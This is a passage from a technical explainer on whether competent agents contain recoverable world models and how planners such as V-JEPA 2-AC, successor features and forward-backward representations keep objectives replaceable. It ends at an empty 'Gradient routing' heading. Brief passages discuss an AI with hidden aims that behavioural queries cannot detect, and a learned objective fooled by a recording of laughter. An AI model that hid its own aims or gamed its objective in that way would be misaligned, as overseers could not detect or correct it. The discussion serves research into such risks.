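The theorem applies equally to an agent with a separate goal component so, as with the umbrella example, none of this is evidence that goals and knowledge are entangled inside the agent.

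### Rational agents are ambiguous too

Assuming perfect rationality removes most of these possibilities but not all of them. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent gives each proposition $A$ a probability $P(A)$ and a desirability $V(A)$. The desirability is the average value of the ways in which $A$ could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if $A$ is true. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed in the 1960s that even a complete ranking of propositions doesn't fix these two functions. If $P$ and $V$ fit the agent's preferences, so do

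$$P'(A)=P(A)\,[\,cV(A)+d\,],\qquad V'(A)=\frac{aV(A)+b}{cV(A)+d}$$

for any constants with $ad-bc>0$, provided that $cV(A)+d$ is positive for every possible proposition and equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true.

Suppose someone thinks tomorrow has a 25% chance of being good, a 50% chance of being ordinary and a 25% chance of being bad, and values these at 1, 0 and −1. Setting $a=d=1$, $b=0$ and $c=\tfrac12$ gives a second person, for whom the chances are 37.5%, 50% and 12.5% and the values are ⅔, 0 and −2. The second person is more optimistic about tomorrow but dreads a bad day more. Both are indifferent between an ordinary day and a day that is certain not to be ordinary, and they agree on every other comparison, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choices between propositions.

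This freedom disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because $c$ then has to be 0. Leonard Savage's older theory also fixes a single set of probabilities, by requiring that an outcome's value not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. But Richens and colleagues point out that theorems like Savage's only fit beliefs to behaviour. It may be possible to assign specific beliefs and desires to an agent that acts completely at random, even if it has learned nothing about its environment.

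Behaviour can still help predict what an agent will do next, even if it doesn't determine the agent's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much it helps when someone has altered the agent's environment. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal world model and chooses whatever that model predicts will turn out best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in its training environment, and that observers can see the quantity the agent maximises.

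The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In its training data, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure, at which treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. It seems safe to predict that the AI will choose treatment 1.

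But the other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure in the data, and nobody knows what either treatment would have done for them if they had. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the AI would choose treatment 0.

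Observers can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. If the agent knows nothing else about the patient, they can rule out treatment 0 when

$$P_1(\text{works},z)\;>\;P_0(\text{works},z)+1-P_0(z)$$

where $z$ is the new blood pressure and the subscripts indicate the treatment. The left side assumes that treatment 1 fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changed, and the right side assumes that treatment 0 works for all of them. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so observers can't rule it out. If 90% of the training patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the comparison would be 0.9 against 0.45 + 0.1, and observers could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

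In other cases, behaviour reveals even less. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't reveal whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes its decisions are perfectly fair.

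Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. The AI may have learned to pursue some stand-in for health. If observers know nothing about how the stand-in relates to health, they can predict nothing about the altered environment. If they know that the stand-in indicates health at least 90% of the time when a patient's real measure does, the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is guaranteed to lie between −0.64 and 0.82, compared with −0.4 to 0.8 when the real goal is known. The new range is only slightly wider, but the original was already too wide to predict the AI's choice.

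### Working out the world from an agent's bets

The medical AI pursues one goal, so observers see only how it ranks a few decisions. Richens and colleagues show that when an agent accepts many different goals, observers can work out the probabilities in its environment from its responses.

Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the state and get from any state to any other. (The two-room world would qualify if we added doors back to the start.) A goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A subgoal might be to be in a certain state at the next step, or to reach that state eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer.

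The agent must be reasonably good at all of these goals up to some maximum depth $D$. More exactly, a bounded goal-conditioned agent with failure rate $\delta$ is a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\Pr(\psi\text{ achieved}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\psi\text{ achieved}\mid\pi')$$

for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $D$. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent has to achieve it at least 60% of the time. The definition concerns only competence. It doesn't require the agent to have any particular architecture or to satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

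The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $p$, and observers want to find $p$. They describe a series of $n$ trials, in each of which the agent goes to $s$, takes action $a$ and either lands in $s'$ (a success) or doesn't. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a version that is easy to work through by hand. It gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

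- take action $a$ first, then get exactly $r$ successes in $n$ trials
- take a different action $b$ first, then get exactly $r+1$ successes in $n$ trials

The opening action has no effect on the trials, so it only shows which bet the agent has taken. Observers repeat the query for each $r$ from 0 to $n-1$ and look for the first $r$ at which the agent chooses $a$.

An agent that never fails picks the more likely alternative. The chance of exactly $r$ successes is $\binom{n}{r}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}$, so the agent prefers $a$ when

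$$\binom{n}{r}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}\;\ge\;\binom{n}{r+1}p^{r+1}(1-p)^{n-r-1}$$

which simplifies to $p\le\frac{r+1}{n+1}$. With $n=9$ and a true probability of 0.33, the first few queries go like this:

| $r$ | Chance of exactly $r$ successes | Chance of exactly $r+1$ successes | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 12.1% | $b$ |
| 1 | 12.1% | 23.8% | $b$ |
| 2 | 23.8% | 27.3% | $b$ |
| 3 | 27.3% | 20.2% | $a$ |

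The choice switches at $r=3$. The last $b$ shows that $p$ is at least 3/10 and the first $a$ shows that it is at most 4/10, so the estimate is the midpoint, 0.35. More trials divide the interval from 0 to 1 more finely. Observers can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

A less reliable agent blurs the switching point. If $\delta$ were 0.2, the agent could accept the 23.8% bet at $r=2$, because that is more than 80% of 27.3%. The switch would then come one query early and the estimate would be 0.25. Lu and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate $\hat p$ is at most

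$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

when $\delta$ is below one half. For nine trials and no failures, this is 0.05.

The original procedure offers "at most $k$ successes" against "more than $k$ successes", so the switch locates the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues prove that its error satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(D-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

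Nine trials require a goal of depth 19, because each trial adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one. With $p=0.33$ and no failures, this bound is about 0.16, much looser than the bound of Lu and colleagues. But it keeps shrinking as goals get deeper, even for an agent that fails often, whereas the $\delta$ term in the other bound stays the same however many trials there are. This looser bound is also weak for rare events. An error of 0.01 is negligible if the true probability is 0.5, but an agent could treat an event with probability 0.001 as impossible and still qualify as competent.

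Depth matters because the bets compare different numbers of successes for the same event, and whether three successes in nine trials are more likely than four depends on the value of $p$. An agent that cares only about the next step never has to make such a comparison. It only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome, not how likely that outcome is. Richens and colleagues call such an agent myopic, and prove that the policy of an optimal one places no limits on any transition probability. This is because its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had identical effects, and in that world any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

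Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then used a simpler version of the procedure to offer the agents bets between a run of successes and a run of failures.

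Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the definition of a bounded agent for any $\delta$ below 1. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the transition probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50, and it levelled off at 0.031 from depth 200. For agents with only 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15 even at depth 600. The error probably levelled off because of mistakes in what the agents had learned, since deeper goals can't reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

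However, these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to choose their bets. The recovery procedure was given only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can reconstruct a model that the researchers already knew was there. The experiment doesn't test whether a network trained end to end, without an explicit model, would become competent enough at these goals for the theorem to apply.

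### Randomness, hidden states and uneven competence

The original theorem covers agents that act deterministically and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. If an agent chooses randomly, observers can look for the point where it becomes more likely to choose $a$ than $b$. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent allowed to do half as well as the best could toss a fair coin for every bet and reveal nothing.

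The extension to partly hidden environments sounds more surprising. An agent in a building where every room looks the same might never know where it is, yet still have to know the building's transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that this follows from the goals in the proof. They have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right room and take the right action as many times as necessary, and seeing where it is wouldn't help. The only real decision is which bet to take at the start, and to choose well the agent has to know the transition probabilities.

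The result might not hold if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent in the building of identical rooms could then be optimal without knowing anything about the layout. The proof would also fail if success had to come quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A bet between one run of successes and one run of failures has only two alternatives, whereas a bet on exactly three successes in nine trials combines 84 possible orderings. For deterministic agents, the simpler bets recover the probabilities with an error that shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$.

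This shows a limitation of all these theorems. The goals in the proofs are close to direct questions about probabilities, such as whether $p$ is above or below 0.4, so it isn't surprising that an agent must have the relevant information to answer them all well. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the tasks people give to AI systems are among them.

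Real agents are also competent in some places and not in others. For deterministic agents that respond only to the current state, Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent is even slightly worse than optimal at some goal, no fixed failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. They construct deeper goals by requiring the agent to achieve the same goal repeatedly, returning to the start each time. An agent that does 95% as well as the best possible agent on one attempt does less than half as well over 14 attempts, since $0.95^{14}\approx0.49$. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it shows how demanding it is to require competence at every goal.

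Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. They offer the agent the bets for that transition and certify the transition if the agent's answers are consistent with the true probability. Someone must already know that probability, perhaps from a simulator or from logs of past behaviour, so the procedure can be used to audit an agent's knowledge but not to discover an unknown world.

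One test used a maze with 625 positions and an agent whose model of it was incomplete. A key and a door sat at transitions that the procedure had certified, and a pen and paper sat at transitions that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it looked for the pen and paper. The result is encouraging, but it partly follows from the test's design, since the procedure certifies only transitions where the agent's answers agree with the truth.

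For transitions without a certificate, behaviour is ambiguous much as it is in Armstrong and Mindermann's work. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A robot that keeps walking into a wall might have a poor planner, or it might be planning perfectly for a building where the wall has a door. Richens and colleagues offer a way to recover the robot's mistaken map if we assume that it acts competently according to that map. But that assumption already attributes a world model to the robot, and the original theorem was meant to prove that it has one.

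### A recoverable model without a part that holds it

All these results concern recoverability, so they leave open whether any one part of the agent holds the transition probabilities.

A small lookup table can reproduce the worked example. For $r$ from 0 to 8, the agent's first actions are $b, b, b, a, a, a, a, a, a$. An agent could store these nine letters and answer each query correctly without doing any arithmetic. The table doesn't contain 0.35 or any other probability. The estimate comes from where the letters change, which depends on the table as a whole. A much larger table, with the right action for every situation and every goal up to some depth, would satisfy the definition of a bounded agent. Observers could recover an accurate world model from it, although it has no separate part for the world and does no planning. Richens and colleagues explicitly say their theorem establishes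 that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

No real agent could store such a table because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A practical agent has to compress its responses, and a reusable model of the world is an efficient way to do it, just as a map of the 20-room building takes less space than separate instructions for every destination. A very general agent is therefore likely to have an internal model. This conclusion rests on efficiency rather than on the theorem, and confirming it requires evidence from inside the network, such as the planning that researchers have found in a network trained to play the puzzle game *Sokoban*.

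The theorem also leaves room for the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations of the world. If Richens and colleagues are right, an agent that can pursue enough different goals must learn how its environment works, but it could do so without anything Brooks would have called an explicit representation.

The result is even less informative about goals. Observers give the agent one goal after another and it responds well to each, so its objective is already replaceable, and the queries recover its knowledge. If training had also left the agent with some aim of its own, these queries would not identify it. An agent whose own aim was to take action $a$ would choose it at $r=0$, and the procedure would estimate $p$ as 0.05 whatever the agent knew. The theorem excludes such agents by assuming competence at the goals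 that observers supply, but someone who suspects that an AI system has hidden aims can't assume this competence.

These agents may also not know enough to cope with a changed environment. Suppose two features, such as a patient's weight and blood pressure, always change together within a single step. An agent can predict every transition, and therefore pursue every goal, without knowing which feature influences the other. The direction of influence would matter only if someone intervened directly on one of them, as the second drug did in the medical example. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

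People sometimes cite the good regulator theorem for the claim that competent agents must contain world models. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem itself shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed mapping as a model.

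The mapping can give the same response every time. Suppose a room stays at a constant temperature in any weather as long as its window is shut. A device that always keeps the window shut is a perfect regulator and counts as a "model" of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense, but nobody could use it to find out whether it is raining. The agent in the betting example, by contrast, has to switch from $b$ to $a$ at the right point, and that point moves when the probability changes enough.

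## Agents built so that their objective can be replaced

The theorems about recovering a world model assume an agent that can already pursue many different goals. One way to build such an agent is to train a world model on data without rewards or goals, and supply an objective only after training. If the agent then pursues the objective successfully, it can't be looking up a stored response to each request, as in the two-entry table, because the model has only learned to predict what happens next.

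### Planning towards a picture

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a system like this for robot arms in two stages. They first trained an encoder, a network that converts images into latent states, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained a predictor to fill in the latent states of the missing parts. Because the system didn't have to predict pixels, it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

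They then froze the encoder's weights and trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of it. This model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, which is a list of seven numbers that specify how the gripper should move, turn, and open or close. The training data was less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It included failed attempts, and nothing in it indicated what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded.

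To give the robot a goal, someone supplies a photograph of the finished scene. In a typical setup, the robot then chooses each action like this:

1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal image into latent states, $z$ and $z_g$.
2. The planner randomly generates 800 possible actions.
3. The world model predicts the latent state $\hat z(a)$ that would follow each action $a$.
4. The planner scores each action by $\|\hat z(a)-z_g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two states. Lower scores are better.
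5. The planner generates new actions similar to the best ones and scores those, for ten rounds in all.
6. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again.

The planner can also score a sequence of actions by feeding each prediction back into the world model. Supplying a different photograph changes only $z_g$, so the agent has separate parts and a replaceable objective.

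Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. They compared the system with Octo, a network that outputs actions directly, after training Octo further on the same collection of robot data with goal images. Octo also always reached the target, but placed the cup in only 15% of trials and the box in 10%. The results favour planning, but they don't isolate the effect of separate parts, because the systems also differ in architecture and earlier training.

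A separate world model isn't enough to make planning practical. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

### Goals that require a detour

For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot received three pictures instead of one. They showed the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so people had already done part of the planning.

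An example shows why the extra goal images matter. Suppose a cup is at position 0 on a table, the arm is at position 5, and the goal image shows both at position 10. If the distance between latent states were the sum of how far the arm and the cup are from their goal positions, it would start at 5 + 10 = 15. Moving the arm to position 10 without the cup would reduce it to 10, while moving left to fetch the cup would raise it to 20 before it could fall to 0. A planner with a short planning horizon would therefore move the arm right and leave it there. But if the first goal image showed the arm holding the cup at position 0, the distance would start at 5 and fall steadily as the arm approached the cup.

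*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that generates its own intermediate goals. The planner has a second world model that predicts further ahead, using compressed summaries of several actions at a time. It uses this model to find a rough route to the goal image. The first latent state on that route becomes the goal for a detailed planner like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC. Both models learn only by predicting latent states, without rewards. With a single goal image, V-JEPA 2-AC never completed the pick-and-place tasks, while the new planner succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. The detailed planner used the same architecture and training data in both cases, so the improvement came from the hierarchy.

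Adding a hierarchy also helped in mazes the models had never seen, raising success on the longest routes from 44% to 83%. On those routes, the best network trained to output actions for a given goal, without a planner, reached 48%, so planning did better only with the hierarchy.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the simpler planner and trained much larger world models. Their largest has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC, and learned from 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. With one goal image, it grasped objects in 67% of trials on a real arm, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. The pick-and-place results so far are:

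| System | Goal images | Pick-and-place success |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Three | 80% (cup), 65% (box) |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One | 0% (cup), 0% (box) |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with a hierarchy | One | 70% (cup), 60% (box) |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One | 27% |

The last row comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that a hierarchy is worth more than a larger model.

Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a network that outputs actions in response to written instructions. It did better than RoboJEPA at picking and placing, succeeding in 53% of trials, but it succeeded in only 5% of grasping trials and 0% of lifting trials, even though picking something up involves grasping and lifting it. Zholus and colleagues suggest that the word "lift" is rare in the robot data, which mostly shows picking and placing. If so, π0.5 has the skill but can't connect it to the request. A planner avoids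 this problem because it never has to learn which actions go with which request. This explanation is only a hypothesis, though, and the two systems differ both in their training and in how people specify goals.

A planner can be given a goal that it can't achieve because its world model can't predict the effects of the necessary actions. Zholus and colleagues tested whether a robot in a simulated kitchen could push an object to a new position. None of their models succeeded with less than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly 100 times what was enough for moving the arm to a given position. The smaller models could encode the picture of the pushed object, but they couldn't predict what pushing would do.

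Training data also limits these systems in less obvious ways. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the camera image which way the arm will move, and the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions until one worked well. They also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data.

### What counts as close to the goal

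A goal image specifies only part of an objective. The planner also needs a way to measure how close each outcome is to the image, and that measure depends on what the encoder keeps. If two scenes differ only in the angle of a mug's handle and the encoder gives them the same latent state, no goal image can make the robot prefer one to the other. The encoder, which is supposed to hold only knowledge, therefore contains part of the objective.

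This happens in practice. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that distinguish between images but omit physical information needed for planning. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) points out that success in moving an object depends on its position and orientation, but the distance between latent states may not reflect either.

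Poor predictions and a poor measure of distance can produce the same failures. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a robot-arm test that helps separate these causes. Replacing only the predictor in a system based on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder, raised the success rate from 35.2% to 58.3%, so poor prediction was part of the problem. The distance measure was also a weak guide when the arm was far from its goal. It matched the arm's physical distance from the goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's measure did, even when both were calculated from real observations instead of predictions.

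Because the measure of distance is separate from the world model, researchers can replace it too. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and compared ordinary distance between latent states with a learned estimate of how far apart in time two states are. In a two-room navigation task, where a wall can separate two points that are close together, the agent succeeded in 100% of trials with the learned estimate and 99% with ordinary distance. In Reacher, which involves moving a jointed arm to a target, it succeeded in 97% and 95%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For moving objects, ordinary distance worked better. The best measure therefore seems to depend on the kind of goal, so someone who replaces the goal picture may also need to replace the measure.

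Another approach is to make the encoder keep more information. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to work out which action connects two successive latent states, and to match its latent states to the recorded positions and movements of physical objects. The system succeeded in 100% of trials in two-room navigation, 98% in pushing a T-shaped block and 87% in moving a cube. This approach works well when the designers can guess which physical quantities future goals will involve, but it doesn't help with a goal that depends on one they left out, such as the cube's temperature.

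*H-JEPA* (2026) argues that a single latent space has to support both predicting small movements and recognising the goal, so it gives each level of a hierarchy its own latent space. A high-level planner can then measure progress without tracking every movement of the gripper. H-JEPA also shows that training a system end to end doesn't necessarily mix its knowledge with an objective, since its encoders and predictors learn together from raw images without being trained for any particular goal.

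### LeCun's cost module

Systems like V-JEPA 2-AC implement part of a plan that Yann LeCun published in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what could happen next, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs. A cost module calculates a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. A configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

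The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot. Designers build it in, and training never changes it. The critic, a trained network, predicts future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) compares the intrinsic cost to basic needs such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and suggests that changes in the critic could represent the influence of culture and other people.

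In this design, the objective is separate but only partly replaceable. The configurator can set a new task, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay as the designers wrote it, so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. Someone who wanted to correct a mistake in the intrinsic cost would know where to find it, which is an advantage over an entangled network.

The critic is less cleanly separated, even though it sits in its own module. It is essentially a value function, so it can go out of date as the stored values in the two-room world did. Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost rises as its battery runs down, and the critic has learned to predict a low cost in the hallway to the charger. That prediction becomes wrong if someone moves the charger or if the designers replace the battery cost.

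The intrinsic cost may also need to contain knowledge. LeCun suggests that an agent could find it pleasant to perceive joy in people nearby. A module that rewards joy has to recognise it, and nobody can write down a simple rule for that. If the designers train a network to recognise joy and then freeze it, the agent's objective will include all of the network's mistakes. A recording of people laughing might satisfy that objective as well as real people would.

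Researchers have so far built the simpler parts of this design. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarises the design as a loop in which the world model predicts the results of possible actions, the cost module evaluates them, and the agent takes the first step of the lowest-cost plan before planning again. V-JEPA 2-AC runs this loop with the distance to a goal image as its cost. It has no built-in drives or critic, and the person who chooses the goal image does the configurator's job. In 2022, Meta AI's list of details still to be worked out included how to train the critic and how to construct the configurator.

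Learned costs are still a subject of research. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) uses simple distances between latent states, which may not suit complex tasks, and suggests adding learned value functions. *VJEPA* (2026), which describes a probabilistic version of the architecture and is unrelated to the similarly named robot system, reviews a similar attempt. Destrade and colleagues trained the latent space so that the distance between two states approximates the value of trying to get from one to the other. This makes planning easier, but the encoder then does part of the critic's job, so the parts are less separate.

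LeCun has since left Meta to run Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and his basic approach hasn't changed. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes specifying a desired state and using a world model to find the actions that lead to it.

### Successor features

Planning every action is slow. The successor representation saves time by storing in advance how often the agent can expect to visit each state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalises it to worlds with too many states to list. The agent predicts the totals of a few features rather than visits to each state. These features measure whatever might matter to a future objective.

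Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of features in state $s$, and let $w$ be a list of weights that gives the importance of each feature. The method assumes that the reward is the weighted sum of the features:

$$R(s)=\phi(s)\cdot w$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_1)+\gamma\,\phi(s_2)+\gamma^2\phi(s_3)+\dots\big]$$

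Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are the states that the agent enters. Since every reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward is the same weighted sum of the feature totals:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) explains that this separates the reward function from the environment's dynamics, and that we can read each weight as a preference for one feature.

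In the two-room world, let the features be "in room A" and "in room B". Then $\psi$ is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right. If room A scores 1 and room B scores 0, $w$ is (1, 0), so left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. When the score in room B rises to 2, someone changes $w$ to (1, 2). Right is now worth 2, and the agent chooses right on its next move without any new experience or planning.

Now suppose someone swaps the two passages, so that left leads to B and right leads to A. The weights are still correct, but $\psi$ is out of date. The agent goes right, where the predicted value is 2, and gets 1. With a learning rate of one half, its prediction for right becomes (½, ½), which is worth 1.5. Another visit changes it to (¾, ¼), which is worth 1.25. The value of right keeps falling towards 1 but never reaches it, while the predicted value of left stays at exactly 1. Unless the agent sometimes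 explores, it will never go left and learn that B is now there.

Successor features depend on the old policy just as the successor representation does, so an agent that has always turned from room B towards C still ignores room D when D becomes valuable. The 2016 paper's solution is to store successor features for several policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ and act on the most favourable prediction:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

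If one of the stored policies turns towards D, the agent will now go right and then turn towards D. The main guarantee of this method, called generalised policy improvement, is that the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as every stored policy (*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, 2018). But if there is also a room E that no stored policy enters, the agent has no reason to look for it, however valuable it is.

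The 2016 paper also proves that an agent should do well on a new task if it has already learned a similar one. A bound of this kind is easy to derive. Suppose one of the stored policies is the best possible for the weights $w'$, and the new reward differs from $\phi\cdot w'$ by at most $\delta$ at each step. Over all future steps, the discounted differences add up to at most $\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\delta/(1-\gamma)$. So under the new reward, the old policy can lose at most this much, and the best policy can gain at most this much. The old policy therefore falls short of the best by at most

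$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the shortfall is at most 20 times the largest difference at any one step. This bound is useful when the new objective is very close to an old one, but weak otherwise.

The features also limit which objectives a user can express. If both rooms have blue carpets and $\phi$ records only the colour of the carpet, no weights can make the agent prefer one room to the other. A weighted sum also can't express "visit A and then B" unless a feature records whether the agent has already visited A. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees survive when the features can't express the reward exactly. The bound above also covers this case if $\delta$ includes the part of the reward that the features miss. But a limit on how badly the agent can do doesn't help much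 when a user wants it to go to room A and can't express that goal with the features.

### Forward-backward representations

Someone has to choose the features, or find a way to learn them, before anyone knows what the agent's future objectives will be. Forward-backward representations learn them from experience without rewards, along with a whole family of policies. Each policy $\pi_z$ has a label $z$, which is a list of numbers. The method trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that multiplying their outputs predicts the agent's future visits. If $M$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_z$, then

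$$M(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how common state $s'$ is in the training data. When a new reward function arrives, the agent multiplies the reward in each state by that state's $B$ and takes the average over the training data:

$$z=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,R(s')\,B(s')$$

An action's value is the sum of the expected visits times the rewards. Substituting the approximation for $M$ gives

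$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,R(s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

The agent takes the action for which this is highest. In the two-room world, suppose rooms A and B are equally common in the data. The networks could learn a $B$ of (2, 0) for room A and (0, 2) for room B, and an $F$ of (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right. Scores of 1 for room A and 2 for room B then give $z$ = ½ × 1 × (2, 0) + ½ × 2 × (0, 2) = (1, 2), so left is correctly valued at 1 and right at 2.

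$F$ has the same role as $\psi$. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same network design for $F$ and for the $\psi$ of a related method. The main difference from a single set of successor features is that $F$ also takes $z$ as an input, so its predictions can change with the objective. If room D becomes valuable, the new $z$ can select a policy that turns towards D, provided the agent learned one during training. Swapping the passages would still make the predictions wrong for every objective.

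The objective is replaceable here and is stored in $z$, separately from the networks. But the agent has no world model that predicts one step at a time. $F$ combines facts about the environment with facts about how the agent would behave, so it would be hard to correct one without the other. The length of $z$ also limits the agent, because a short list can't distinguish all possible reward functions in a complicated world.

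Humanoid robots are hard to control with this method because they have many joints and fall over easily. According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), earlier methods of this kind do well in simple environments but struggle with humanoids, partly because an agent that explores without a goal rarely finds useful movements. The paper introduces FB-CPR, which trains forward-backward representations while using recordings of movement to keep the policies close to useful behaviour. The trained model can copy a recorded movement, reach a given pose or maximise a new reward without further training. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) reports that Motivo, a humanoid controller trained with FB-CPR, runs in real time, which is a large practical advantage over a planner that takes 16 seconds to choose each action.

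*BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same algorithm. Its model learns from reward-free practice in a simulator and from unlabelled motion-capture recordings. People can then prompt it with a movement to follow or a reward to maximise. It can also adapt further with a little more experience.

The recordings make this approach workable, but they also make the agent less neutral between objectives. A policy that must stay close to recorded human movement will probably be good at walking and reaching, but it may do badly if the reward requires movements that no person would make, even if the robot's body allows them. In effect, the training gives the agent a preference for human-like movement that changing $z$ doesn't remove.

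### Gradient routing

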